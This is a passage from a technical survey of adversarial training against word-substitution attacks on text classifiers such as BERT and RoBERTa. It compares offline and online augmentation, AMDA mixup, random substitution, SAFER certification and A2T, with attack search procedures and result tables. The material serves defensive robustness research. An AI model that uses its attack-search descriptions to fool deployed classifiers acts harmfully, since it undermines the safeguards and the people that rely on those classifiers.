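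The TextAttack experiment seems to show wider benefits. Training with TextFooler raised the recurrent network's accuracy under that attack from 2.2% to 29.6%, and under BAE from 25.5% to 39.4%. Under HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose word swaps, accuracy fell from 64.6% to 55.8%. HotFlip's attack success rate also fell, from 16.5% to 9.9%, but this makes the attack look less effective only because the rate is calculated relative to clean accuracy, which had dropped 15 points. A classifier with that large a drop may resist swaps partly because its predictions depend less on the words.

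### Why the gain is limited

Suppose a classifier adds up a weight for each word, subtracts 1 and predicts "positive" if the result is above zero. The text is "a moving film with a fine cast", and the substitution sets allow "touching" for "moving" and "splendid" for "fine". "Touching" and "splendid" appeared too rarely in the training data for the classifier to learn that they are praise. All other words have a weight of zero.

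| Word | Weight before retraining | Weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| moving | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| touching | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| fine | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| splendid | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Before retraining, the original text scores 2.0 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.0. A greedy attack replaces "moving" with "touching", which lowers the score to −0.5, and then stops. The developer adds "a touching film with a fine cast" as a positive example and retrains. The weight of "touching" rises, but so does the weight of "fine", which appears in both versions and helps the model classify both correctly. If training also penalises large weights, it can then reduce the weight of "moving".

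| Version | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| moving, fine | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| touching, fine | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| moving, splendid | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| touching, splendid | −1.9 | −1.2 |

Retraining has corrected the error caused by the swap that the attack found. But swapping "fine" for "splendid", which was harmless before, now changes the label because the classifier has come to depend on "fine". The classifier mislabeled the version with both swaps before retraining and still does. The attack never tested that version because one swap was enough to change the label. If the developer tested only on the saved example, the retrained classifier would pass.

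Ivgi and Berant estimate that an average IMDB review has about 2.3 × 10^64 allowed versions, even with strict filters and a cap of 10% on changed words. Offline augmentation typically adds one of them per attacked text. Their average SST-2 sentence has only 28 allowed versions, few enough to add them all. For long texts, one response is to seek a mathematical guarantee that covers every allowed version at once, as *S-GBT* (2026) does.

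The count overstates the difficulty somewhat, because a classifier doesn't have to learn each version separately. Once it learns from one review that "touching" is praise, it can apply that to every other review containing the word. This may be why retraining on a small sample can help. Retraining helps less when an error depends on a particular combination of words, or when the attack keeps choosing the same few substitutes.

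### Mixing clean and adversarial examples

Si and colleagues tried to cover more of the space without running more attacks. Their method is AMDA, short for Adversarial and Mixup Data Augmentation, which some papers call MixADA. It starts with ordinary offline augmentation, then applies mixup, a technique from image classification that trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples. Words have no averages, so AMDA takes the vectors that the model computes for two texts at one of its upper layers, and mixes those:

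```
h  =  λ · h_i  +  (1 − λ) · h_j
t  =  λ · y_i  +  (1 − λ) · y_j
```

Here h_i and h_j are the vectors for the two texts, and y_i and y_j are their labels, written as lists with a 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The remaining layers process the mixture h, and training pushes the model's output towards the mixed label t. If λ is 0.7, a clean favourable review mixed with an altered unfavourable one gets a target of 70% positive and 30% negative. A pair can be two clean texts, two adversarial ones, or one of each. *Adapters Mixup* (2024) points out that when a clean text is mixed with an adversarial one, setting λ to 0 or 1 reduces this to ordinary training on one of the two.

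The full loss is the ordinary loss on every clean and adversarial text plus a penalty for the distance between the model's output and t on the mixtures. AMDA draws a new λ at random for each pair. A shape parameter controls whether the draws tend to fall near 0.5 or near 0 or 1, but no single setting worked best across datasets. Of the two variants, TMix mixes the vectors of every word or word piece, while SMix mixes only the vector the model uses to represent the whole text.

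Si and colleagues generated new adversarial examples against every model, but tested each augmented model only with the attack that had produced its training examples. The table gives accuracy under attack. Mixup by itself uses no adversarial examples, and its column shows the TMix variant.

| Model and data | Attack | Undefended | Plain augmentation | Mixup alone | AMDA, TMix | AMDA, SMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
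| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 14.8% | 27.2% | 21.2% | 38.8% | 31.5% |
| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.0% | 9.0% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 24.2% | 25.8% | 43.2% | 51.0% | 60.9% |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.6% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 17.4% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 28.4% | 25.3% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 41.9% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.4% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 16.8% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 28.1% | 24.8% | 44.1% | 50.4% | 55.1% |
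| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 6.4% | 12.5% | 21.1% | 51.8% | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | PWWS | 47.5% | 67.0% | 45.7% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | TextFooler | 25.5% | 44.6% | 26.6% | 56.3% | 51.3% |

Plain augmentation works well only on AG News. Under PWWS, RoBERTa trained with it is slightly less accurate than the undefended model on both review datasets, though the difference is small enough to come from the random seed. Both AMDA variants beat plain augmentation in every row, and clean accuracy never falls more than 1.6 points below the undefended model's.

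The most striking result is RoBERTa's rise in attacked accuracy from 6.4% to 51.8% on IMDB, but it is not typical. The same variant raised BERT only from 1.6% to 4.5% under the same attack. The IMDB test also used just 488 reviews. However, attacked accuracy may understate the benefit in some rows. PWWS had to replace 59.7% of the words on average to fool RoBERTa with the TMix variant on IMDB, compared with 37.5% before, and a review changed that much may no longer fit its original label.

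AMDA's advantage over plain augmentation may also depend on the attack's settings. Li and colleagues capped the share of words an attack could change and found that the two methods performed about equally for BERT under TextFooler.

The saved examples target an old model, and studies disagree on whether generating new ones during training works better. Si and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa on SST-2, producing a new batch at each pass through the data, and got worse results than with saved examples. The SMix variant's accuracy fell from 41.9% to 28.8% under PWWS and from 16.8% to 7.7% under TextFooler. They suspect that examples aimed at a half-trained model in the first few passes are too easy to be useful. Ivgi and Berant, who mixed new adversarial examples with clean texts at every training step, got better results than with saved examples.

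## Generating new adversarial examples at every training step

In the worked example with "touching" and "fine", retraining on a saved adversarial example fixed one error and created another. Online augmentation generates new adversarial examples against the current model throughout training. A later attack would therefore expose the new error by swapping "fine" for "splendid", and training would correct it too.

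Ivgi and Berant combine unaltered and adversarial texts in each batch. On IMDB, a batch contains 24 unaltered reviews and 24 others altered by attacking the current model. The model takes one training step on all 48, weighted equally, and the next attack uses the updated model. In each epoch, every training text appears once unaltered and once altered, so N texts give 2N examples. This corresponds to α = 1 in the training objective given earlier.

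### What one epoch costs

Suppose the training set has 20,000 texts and the attack may run the model up to 1,000 times on each. Training on a text takes about as long as running the model three times, because the backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes roughly twice as long as the forward pass.

```
ordinary epoch:            20,000 × 3      =      60,000 runs
attacks:                   20,000 × 1,000  =  20,000,000 runs
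training on both halves:   40,000 × 3      =     120,000 runs
online epoch:                                 20,120,000 runs, about 335 times as many
```

On a machine that classifies 500 texts a second, an ordinary epoch takes two minutes and an online epoch about 11 hours. Ivgi and Berant measured slowdowns of 249 and 280 times on long texts, using a search that always spends its whole budget. These are a little below the estimate, probably because a graphics card can process larger batches when it isn't computing gradients.

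An attack that stops when the label changes needs less computation, but it saves less as the model becomes more robust, because more attacks run to their limit. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan et al., 2019) ruled out searching at every step as "prohibitively slow". Later methods reduce the computation by generating examples once per epoch, as A2T does, or by using a simpler attack. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) attacks half of each batch but replaces only one word per text, which it chooses with gradients.

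### Best-first search

Ivgi and Berant's own attack, BFF (best-first search over a factorized graph), can return to altered texts it has passed over because it keeps them in a heap, a data structure that always gives access to the entry with the lowest score. The score here is the probability of the correct label.

1. BFF takes the lowest-scoring text from the heap, which at first contains only the original.
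2. It tests each replaceable position by masking the word and running the classifier. In practice the "mask" is a random synonym, because the attack needs to know how the classifier reacts to different wording, not to a missing word.
3. It takes the position whose test gave the lowest score and tries each substitute there.
4. It adds the texts it has scored to the heap.
5. If the label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it returns to step 1, where the lowest-scoring text may belong to a different branch. When the budget runs out, it returns the most damaging text it has found.

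Choosing the position first saves many runs. An average IMDB review in this experiment has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each. Testing every substitute would take about 350 runs per step, while testing each position and then the substitutes at one of them takes about 101. A limit of 1,000 runs therefore allows almost ten steps instead of about three.

Ivgi and Berant illustrate the value of the heap with a short film review. One swap lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, and another lowers it to 0.65. Two combinations would fool the classifier, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, but both include the second swap and not the first. A greedy search makes the first swap, never undoes it, and misses both combinations. BFF also starts with the 0.60 text. If everything it finds from there scores above 0.65, BFF returns to the 0.65 text, now the lowest in the heap, and finds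 the 0.40 combination.

### Ivgi and Berant's experiment

The experiment used two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and BoolQ, a set of 16,000 yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. BERT-base classified the reviews and RoBERTa-large answered the questions. Attacks could change up to 10% of the words, and in BoolQ only words in the paragraph. Each substitute had to keep the part of speech and pass checks on fluency and sentence similarity. An attack could run the model up to 1,000 times per text in training and 2,000 times in testing. A test text counted as correct under attack only if neither BFF nor TextFooler could change the answer.

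To check the labels, 25 graduate students classified original and altered texts. They correctly classified 98.0% of the original IMDB reviews and 96.0% of those that BFF had altered. On BoolQ, their accuracy fell from 89.0% to 83.5%, so some of the models' errors on that dataset may be reasonable answers to paragraphs whose meaning had changed.

Each pair of figures below shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. Training time is given as a multiple of ordinary training time. "Random, 4" means adding four randomly altered versions of each training text, made without running the model. The online random search tries 1,000 random versions and trains on the most damaging one.

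| Training method | SST-2 | Cost | IMDB | Cost | BoolQ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.9 / 80.5 | 1 | 93.4 / 41.2 | 1 | 84.5 / 50.0 | 1 |
| FreeLB | 92.5 / 82.1 | 1.8 | 93.9 / 62.5 | 1.8 | 85.5 / 55.8 | 3.9 |
| Random, 1 | 91.9 / 83.5 | 1.9 | 93.5 / 50.3 | 1.5 | 85.6 / 52.2 | 2.1 |
| Random, 4 | 91.6 / 83.6 | 3.8 | 93.7 / 57.0 | 4.5 | 85.5 / 58.4 | 5.1 |
| Random, 8 | 91.1 / 83.3 | 5.4 | 93.8 / 60.9 | 8.0 | 86.1 / 61.3 | 9.3 |
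| Random, 12 | 91.5 / 84.2 | 6.3 | 93.7 / 60.1 | 11.5 | 85.8 / 63.0 | 13.2 |
| Offline TextFooler | 91.2 / 83.5 | 3.0 | 93.4 / 49.0 | 56.1 | 86.5 / 61.5 | 8.6 |
| Offline BFF | 91.8 / 84.6 | 5.4 | 93.7 / 54.3 | 60.0 | 85.8 / 62.3 | 63.2 |
| Online random search | 91.7 / 84.9 | 14.8 | 94.1 / 68.5 | 249.3 | 85.6 / 66.0 | 280.4 |
| Online TextFooler | 91.3 / 84.0 | 3.9 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 58.0 | 86.0 / 65.3 | 28.1 |
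| Online BFF | 91.7 / 85.3 | 21.1 | 94.2 / 78.9 | 270.7 | 86.5 / 68.7 | 215.9 |

Online BFF gave the highest attacked accuracy on all three datasets and barely reduced clean accuracy, but it took about 20 to 270 times as long as ordinary training. Most figures are averages of three runs, although the slowest IMDB and BoolQ models were run only once. For the IMDB models with repeated runs, the standard deviation was at most 2.1 points, so online BFF's ten-point lead there is unlikely to be due to chance.

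Online TextFooler looks like a better choice than the offline version. On IMDB, it raised accuracy under attack from 49.0% to 67.4% and took almost the same time. The timings must be rough, though, because the online run attacked each review in all three epochs and the offline run attacked it only once.

Training on four to eight random versions of each text worked about as well as training on offline adversarial examples, or better, and on IMDB it took roughly a tenth of the computation. The saving depended on the dataset. Offline TextFooler took less computation on SST-2, where there is little to search, and on BoolQ it matched the results of eight random versions with slightly less computation.

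On IMDB, FreeLB, which shifts word vectors slightly in directions that raise the loss, beat every offline method in Ivgi and Berant's table with less than twice the compute of ordinary training. They write that search-based attacks dramatically outperform FreeLB, but on IMDB this holds only for the online versions.

Testing with BFF favours a model trained against BFF, so the next table lists the IMDB accuracies that Ivgi and Berant report under each attack separately.

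| Training method | Random combinations | TextFooler | Genetic | BFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline random search | 74.8% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 52.9% |
| Offline BFF | 75.4% | 76.9% | 64.1% | 58.6% |
| Online random search | 87.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 68.5% |
| Online TextFooler | 81.1% | 84.2% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| Online BFF | 87.0% | 84.9% | 81.9% | 79.0% |

Online BFF training gives the best or joint best result in every column. Gains from online training also carry over between attacks much better than offline gains. Under the BFF attack, online TextFooler training raised accuracy by 19.8 points, compared with 2.6 for the offline version. Attacking the current model is probably only part of the reason, since an online run also shows the model up to three altered versions of each review over three epochs, while the offline run repeats the same one.

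### Random substitution as a defence of its own

The random versions in Ivgi and Berant's experiment stayed fixed throughout training. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduces a method that draws new ones in every epoch. For each text, it picks what share of the words to replace, within set limits, then picks the words and a random synonym for each. The altered text replaces the original in the batch, so the training set doesn't grow. The method also makes random substitutions whenever the trained model classifies a text.

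A convolutional network on IMDB kept 81.2% accuracy under PWWS with this defence, compared with 13.5% for the undefended network and 10.5% after training on PWWS examples. Its clean accuracy was 87.8%, about the same as the undefended network's 87.6%. Jia and colleagues had tried random substitution during training alone, also with a convolutional network on IMDB, and reached only 35.2% accuracy under the genetic attack.

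Much of that gap probably comes from the substitutions at test time. When PWWS compares two scores, part of any difference is due to which synonyms the defence randomly drew. The attack can therefore fail because its measurements are noisy, even if the network is no more robust. Wang and Wang did not test the trained network with the random substitutions switched off, so their results don't show how much of the gain comes from training.

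*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) also trains on randomly altered batches, and it uses the randomness to prove a property of the classifier. To classify a text, it creates many random versions, runs the model on each and takes a majority vote. It picks each word in a version with equal probability from the original word's perturbation set, which contains up to K similar words. A separate synonym set lists the swaps the attacker is allowed to make.

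The proof depends on how much the perturbation sets overlap. Suppose an attacker swaps "film" for "movie". If 99 of the 100 words in the perturbation set for "film" are also in the set for "movie", the two texts produce the same random versions 99% of the time, given suitably paired draws. Let q_i be the smallest such overlap between word i and any of its synonyms. If the attacker may change every word in a text of L words, no label's share of the vote can move by more than Q:

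```
Q = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × ... × q_L
certified if:   (share for the correct label) − (share for the runner-up)  >  2Q
```

If 20 words each have an overlap of 0.99, Q is 0.18, so with two labels the correct one needs just over 68% of the vote. With 100 such words, Q is 0.63 and even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Long reviews can pass only because many words have an overlap of exactly 1. Ye and colleagues build the perturbation sets by following chains of synonyms. If a chain connects no more than K words, they all share one set, so swapping one for another doesn't change the vote.

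Raising K makes this more common, but it also admits less similar words. With K = 20, a convolutional network on IMDB had 88.5% clean accuracy and 65.6% certified accuracy, the share of texts it provably classifies correctly under every allowed substitution. With K = 100, certified accuracy rose to 81.2% while clean accuracy was 88.1%. With K = 1,000, clean accuracy fell to 67.5% and certified accuracy to 65.1%. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, the resulting chains joined 19,122 of their 50,000 words into one group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

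SAFER with BERT reached 87.35% certified accuracy on IMDB. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler was only 39.5%, though still far above the undefended model's 10.3%. The results are compatible because the proof covers swaps within the defender's synonym sets, and the benchmark's attacker used different ones. The benchmark also averaged the model's raw scores over the random versions of each text instead of taking a vote.

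On AG News, SAFER kept 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler with averaged scores and 78.6% with a vote. If all 100 random versions of a text get the correct label both before and after a swap, the vote doesn't change, so the attack can't use it to choose the next swap. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing with averaged scores.

An attacker can try to remove the randomness by submitting the same text repeatedly and averaging the outputs. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), which adds randomness inside the model, acknowledges that averaging should roughly recover the undefended model's word-importance scores, but does not test this. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) tested averaging against random changes to the text, including synonym substitution, and report that it raised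 attack success very little.

Recent work on large language models still uses voting but does not train the model, because it treats the model as a black box. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) randomly replaces words with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning and takes the vote only over the largest group. The argument that this grouping strengthens the guarantee assumes that it moves votes towards the leading label.

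### Why the results for random substitution differ

The studies disagree partly because they compared random substitution with different methods. Ivgi and Berant compared it with offline augmentation, which is weak on long texts. Jia and colleagues compared it with interval bound propagation (IBP), which trains on an upper limit for the loss over all allowed versions of a text. Both studies tested four random versions per text without randomness at test time, so we can calculate how much of the best method's gain random substitution achieved in each. The best method was IBP for Jia and colleagues and online BFF for Ivgi and Berant.

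| Data and model | Study | Undefended | Four random versions | Best method | Share of best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, bag of words | Jia | 40.5% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 81% |
| SST-2, BERT | Ivgi | 80.5% | 83.6% | 85.3% | 65% |
| BoolQ, RoBERTa | Ivgi | 50.0% | 58.4% | 68.7% | 45% |
| IMDB, BERT | Ivgi | 41.2% | 57.0% | 78.9% | 42% |
| IMDB, convolutional network | Jia | 7.9% | 35.2% | 75.0% | 41% |

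By this measure, the studies closely agree that random substitution achieves most of the available gain on texts of eight or nine words and less than half on long ones. Four random versions are a fair sample of the 28 that an average SST-2 sentence allows. In a long review, the worst version may combine many harmful swaps. If ten words each have one harmful choice out of four, only about one random version in a million contains all ten.

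More samples do little to fix this. Jia and colleagues trained on up to 64 random versions of each review, but their models still weren't highly robust and remained vulnerable to attacks that changed many words. In Ivgi and Berant's experiment, going from eight versions to twelve brought no gain on IMDB.

Attack strength explains much of the difference in absolute accuracy. Jia and colleagues let the genetic attack change every word that had a substitute, while Ivgi and Berant capped changes at 10%. Even under the same rules, the model trained with online random search kept 87.0% accuracy against random combinations but 68.5% against BFF.

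Results also depend on whether the defender trains on the attacker's synonyms. When Li and colleagues gave SAFER the attacker's synonym set, its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 31.8% to 46.6%. Similarly, in *SCAT* (2023), models pretrained with synonym substitution resisted TextFooler well but BERT-Attack poorly. Even knowing the attack may not be enough. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition to detect machine-written text, synonym swaps were among the three hardest attacks even though entrants had the code that generated them.

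Pretraining seems to matter less than these differences in testing. Random Substitution Encoding reached its high scores with small networks that had no pretraining beyond word vectors. When SAFER was applied to both BERT and a convolutional network, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB was about six points higher. In the table above, BERT also starts from a much higher accuracy on IMDB, partly because it faced a more restricted attack. Random substitution still achieves almost the same share of the best gain for both models.

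## A2T: adversarial training with a cheaper greedy attack

Online training with BFF gave BERT the highest attacked accuracy on IMDB, but it took about 270 times as long as ordinary training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, propose a faster method called A2T ("Attacking to Training"). It generates new adversarial examples once per epoch, for only part of the training set, using a faster version of TextFooler's greedy search. A2T is also the name of the attack itself.

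### The training loop

1. A2T trains the model for one epoch on the clean training set.
2. It shuffles the training set and attacks the texts one after another, using the current model.
3. It keeps every altered text that changes the model's answer, with the original label, and skips texts on which the attack fails. It stops when the adversarial examples amount to 20% of the training set, or when it runs out of texts.
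4. It trains for one epoch on the clean texts and the adversarial examples together.
5. It discards the adversarial examples and repeats steps 2 to 4 twice, which makes three adversarial epochs in all.

A2T's objective is the sum given earlier with α = 1, so each altered text has the same weight as a clean one. Adversarial examples make up a sixth of the texts in an adversarial epoch, compared with half in Ivgi and Berant's method. A2T keeps all the clean texts, whereas the TextAttack routine of Morris and colleagues replaces them.

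Yoo and Qi generate the adversarial examples before each epoch, instead of before each training step, to save memory. The attack needs a second neural network to check similarity, and a model in training already fills much of the graphics card's memory with the intermediate results needed to compute gradients. The drawback is that the model changes during the epoch, so later batches contain examples that target an outdated version.

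A2T's 20% target counts only successful attacks, so it usually has to attack many more than 20% of the training texts. Against BERT on MR, the attack succeeds on about 21% of test texts. If the rate is similar on training texts, the first adversarial epoch must attack nearly the whole training set. On IMDB, the success rate starts at 43% and falls to 13% after training. At 13%, attacking all 20,000 training reviews would yield about 2,600 adversarial examples, short of the 4,000 that A2T aims for.

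The previous section's way of counting model runs gives a rough upper limit on the cost. During training, the attack may query the model 200 times per text, and ranking the words costs about three more runs. Suppose 40% of the attacks succeed:

```
ordinary epoch:          20,000 × 3    =     60,000 runs
attacks:                 10,000 × 203  =  2,030,000 runs
training on both sets:   24,000 × 3    =     72,000 runs
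A2T epoch:                                2,102,000 runs, about 35 times as many
```

If A2T has to attack all 20,000 reviews, the ratio rises to about 69. Both figures are far below 335, the ratio for attacking every text with a limit of 1,000 queries. They exclude the similarity checks, but they are also based on every attack using its full budget, which successful attacks rarely do.

### Ranking every word with one backward pass

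TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one and running the classifier again, so a text of 215 words needs 215 extra runs. A2T ranks them by the gradient of the loss. The importance of word x_i is

```
I(x_i)  =  ‖ ∇_{e_i} L(θ, x, y) ‖₁
```

Here e_i is the word's vector, and the gradient shows how fast the loss L changes as each number in that vector changes. The L1 norm, written ‖ ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values. If the gradient were (0.3, −0.5, 0.1), the word's importance would be 0.9, and shifting each number in its vector by up to a small amount ε could raise the loss by at most about 0.9ε. BERT and RoBERTa split rare words into pieces, so A2T averages over the pieces to get one score per word.

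A single backward pass gives the gradient for every word vector, however many words the text has. The pass starts from the loss and works back through the layers to the input, using the results from each layer to compute those for the one before it. TextFooler's ranking instead queries the model once per word, so with a limit of 200 queries, it would use them all on an average IMDB review before the attack had tried any substitutes.

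The ranking is approximate because a gradient describes the effect of tiny shifts in a word's vector, while a swap moves the vector to that of another word. The formula also doesn't account for which substitutes are available. This probably does little harm, since Yoo and colleagues had found in their comparison of search methods that attacks using even a random word order succeeded nearly as often as those using deletion ranking in some settings.

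After ranking the words, A2T goes down the list as TextFooler does. For each word, it takes the 20 nearest neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings and removes those with a different part of speech or a word similarity below 0.8. The altered text must have a sentence similarity of at least 0.9 to the original and differ from it in at most 10% of the words.

### Where the time goes

Yoo and Qi timed three attacks on 1,000 IMDB texts against BERT.

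| Attack | Total time | Time per text |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17,268 s | 17.3 s |
| TextFooler with gradient ranking | 8,760 s | 8.8 s |
| A2T | 5,988 s | 6.0 s |

Changing the ranking alone nearly halves the time and accounts for three quarters of the total reduction. The rest comes from the other differences between the two attacks, whose effects Yoo and Qi do not measure separately.

A2T and TextFooler use different models to check sentence similarity. TextFooler uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can take up 9 gigabytes of GPU memory. A2T uses a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained to rate the similarity of two sentences. It needs a tenth of the memory and less computation.

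A2T also looks up each word's neighbours in advance and stores them, since counter-fitted embeddings give a word the same neighbours in every text. Yoo and Qi tested a variant, A2T-MLM, that takes its 20 candidates from BERT's masked language model instead. Those candidates depend on the surrounding words, so the attack has to run the language model on each text. A2T-MLM drops the minimum word similarity but keeps the other filters.

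### Robustness against six attacks

Yoo and Qi trained BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with three random seeds each, and attacked 1,000 test texts. In these tests, the two A2T attacks could make up to 2,000 queries per text, and the other attacks up to 5,000. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, in percent, after ordinary training, A2T training and A2T-MLM training, in that order.

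| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 / 12.7 / 34.5 | 20.9 / 13.2 / 18.9 | 25.4 / 11.5 / 21.0 | 53.3 / 15.6 / 47.2 |
| A2T-MLM | 76.6 / 61.7 / 48.3 | 37.7 / 33.2 / 24.7 | 47.1 / 42.5 / 27.9 | 77.9 / 76.7 / 37.1 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 / 66.0 / 88.2 | 91.6 / 90.6 / 89.0 | 55.9 / 57.9 / 67.7 | 97.5 / 92.2 / 94.1 |
| PWWS | 87.5 / 70.9 / 87.1 | 82.1 / 80.4 / 81.3 | 67.9 / 65.4 / 72.2 | 98.5 / 97.5 / 97.5 |
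| BAE | 60.5 / 46.7 / 52.4 | 52.6 / 51.5 / 43.8 | 37.8 / 34.4 / 31.3 | 76.7 / 75.9 / 60.9 |
| Particle swarm | 43.8 / 16.5 / 29.9 | 81.6 / 73.2 / 75.4 | 40.3 / 26.4 / 34.4 | 92.1 / 89.1 / 89.7 |

A2T works best against its own attack, whose success rate on IMDB falls by 70%. TextFooler's falls by only 22%. BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB was 93.97% after ordinary training and 94.49% after A2T training, so its accuracy under TextFooler was:

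```
ordinary training:   93.97% × (1 − 0.850)  =  14.1%
A2T training:        94.49% × (1 − 0.660)  =  32.1%
```

The formula applies because these success rates must exclude texts that the model misclassified before the attack. Otherwise, TextFooler could not reach 97.5% on SNLI, where BERT's clean accuracy is only 90.3%. For IMDB, the same conversion gives a rise from 11.7% to 27.5% under PWWS, from 37.1% to 50.4% under BAE and from 52.8% to 78.9% under particle swarm.

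These gains are useful, particularly because PWWS and particle swarm take their substitutes from WordNet and HowNet, which A2T training never uses. The particle swarm result may overstate the defence's effectiveness, though. In the earlier comparison of search methods, that attack used over 20,000 queries on an average Yelp review. A limit of 5,000 queries would stop many searches early on long texts, so a defence that only slows the attack can look very effective.

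On MR and SNLI, A2T training hardly helps BERT against the other attacks. TextFooler still succeeds on 90.6% of MR reviews, which leaves BERT with an accuracy of 8.0%, up from 7.2%. A2T's 10% cap on changed words may explain this. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words in an average MR review and 18.5% in an SNLI hypothesis. A2T can change at most two words in a 20-word review, so the model never trains on texts with as many changes as TextFooler typically makes. On IMDB, where A2T training does help, TextFooler changed 6.1% of the words, well within the cap.

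Yelp reviews are also long, but TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose from 55.9% to 57.9%. This two-point change could easily come from the random seed, and the rate against RoBERTa fell from 74.5% to 68.7%. Still, the gains on Yelp are much smaller than on IMDB. The cap may explain this too, because TextFooler changed 13.9% of the words in Yelp reviews when Jin and colleagues attacked BERT.

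Across both models and the four attacks from other papers, A2T training lowered the attack success rate in 30 of 32 comparisons, though by less than three points in nine of those 30. Yoo and Qi also report that the A2T-trained model correctly classified most saved adversarial examples for IMDB, but Si and colleagues showed that changing the random seed can have much the same effect.

Part of the benefit on IMDB may come from training on more varied text. Yoo and Qi compared A2T with two data augmentation methods that use no attack. Back-translation turns a text into German and back, and SSMBA hides some words and has a language model fill the gaps. Each produced about as many new texts as A2T did. SSMBA reduced the A2T attack's success on IMDB from 42.9% to 29.5%, nearly half of the reduction that A2T training achieved. The A2T-MLM attack succeeded slightly less often after SSMBA (59.6%)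 than after A2T training (61.7%). SSMBA had little or no effect on MR and SNLI, and Yoo and Qi did not test it against TextFooler or the other published attacks.

### A2T against A2T-MLM

A2T generally makes BERT more robust than A2T-MLM does. Across the four attacks from other papers, A2T led to a lower attack success rate in 11 of 16 comparisons, and A2T-MLM increased BERT's vulnerability to TextFooler on IMDB and Yelp. For RoBERTa, A2T-MLM did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. For example, TextFooler's success rate against RoBERTa on IMDB fell from 95.2% to 82.4% with A2T and to 72.9% with A2T-MLM.

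A2T-MLM lowers ordinary accuracy. The next table gives accuracy in percent after ordinary, A2T and A2T-MLM training. Where the training and test datasets differ, the figures measure cross-domain accuracy, meaning accuracy on a kind of text that the model did not train on. MNLI contains sentence pairs like SNLI's, but from a wider range of writing.

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
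| IMDB | IMDB | 93.97 / 94.49 / 93.05 | 95.26 / 95.57 / 94.71 |
| MR | MR | 85.40 / 85.61 / 83.80 | 87.52 / 88.03 / 86.49 |
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.34 / 96.68 / 95.85 | 97.26 / 97.45 / 96.84 |
| SNLI | SNLI | 90.29 / 90.16 / 87.87 | 91.56 / 91.16 / 88.56 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 92.13 / 92.50 / 90.67 | 94.09 / 94.41 / 94.48 |
| MR | Yelp | 90.60 / 88.45 / 85.32 | 93.42 / 93.45 / 92.93 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.31 / 89.24 / 85.01 | 91.94 / 91.86 / 90.44 |
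| SNLI | MNLI | 73.34 / 73.79 / 70.93 | 77.66 / 77.88 / 74.82 |

Yoo and Qi conclude that A2T can improve both kinds of accuracy. Accuracy rises in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but every gain is below one point and most are below half a point. The safer conclusion is that A2T training causes little or no loss of accuracy. The main exception is BERT trained on MR, which loses about two points on Yelp. A2T-MLM lowers accuracy in all but one comparison, by up to 5.3 points.

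They attribute these losses to mislabelled examples, because a masked language model can propose words that change a text's meaning. SNLI has the largest losses in clean accuracy, which fits this explanation because even a small change in meaning can change the correct label in natural language inference.

This is better evidence that bad substitutes harm training than the small experiments described earlier, because the two methods share the same training loop. But the A2T-MLM attack succeeds far more often, so it can always find enough adversarial examples to reach 20% of the training set, while A2T may fall short. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from training on more adversarial examples rather than worse ones. Mislabelled examples could also help explain why A2T-MLM makes RoBERTa more robust, because a model that has learned to ignore some changes of meaning is harder to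 fool with any kind of word swap.

### How many texts to attack

Yoo and Qi tested the 20% setting by training BERT on IMDB with targets for the number of adversarial examples ranging from 0% to 100% of the training set. The model trained with 20% resisted the A2T and A2T-MLM attacks better than the others, and higher targets brought no consistent gain. Yoo and Qi conclude that the exact percentage matters little and that a small one saves time. Si and colleagues had similarly found that attacking more of SST-2 did not reliably help.

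A2T's training loop probably explains some of this insensitivity to the target. The attack succeeds on 43% of IMDB test reviews at first and on fewer as training proceeds. When the target exceeds the success rate, A2T runs out of texts to attack before reaching it, so targets of 60%, 80% and 100% should all produce about the same number of adversarial examples. The experiment therefore supports using a low target, but it can't show what would happen if the model trained on an adversarial version of every review. Ivgi and Berant's online training did that and produced large gains on IMDB.

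### Later results

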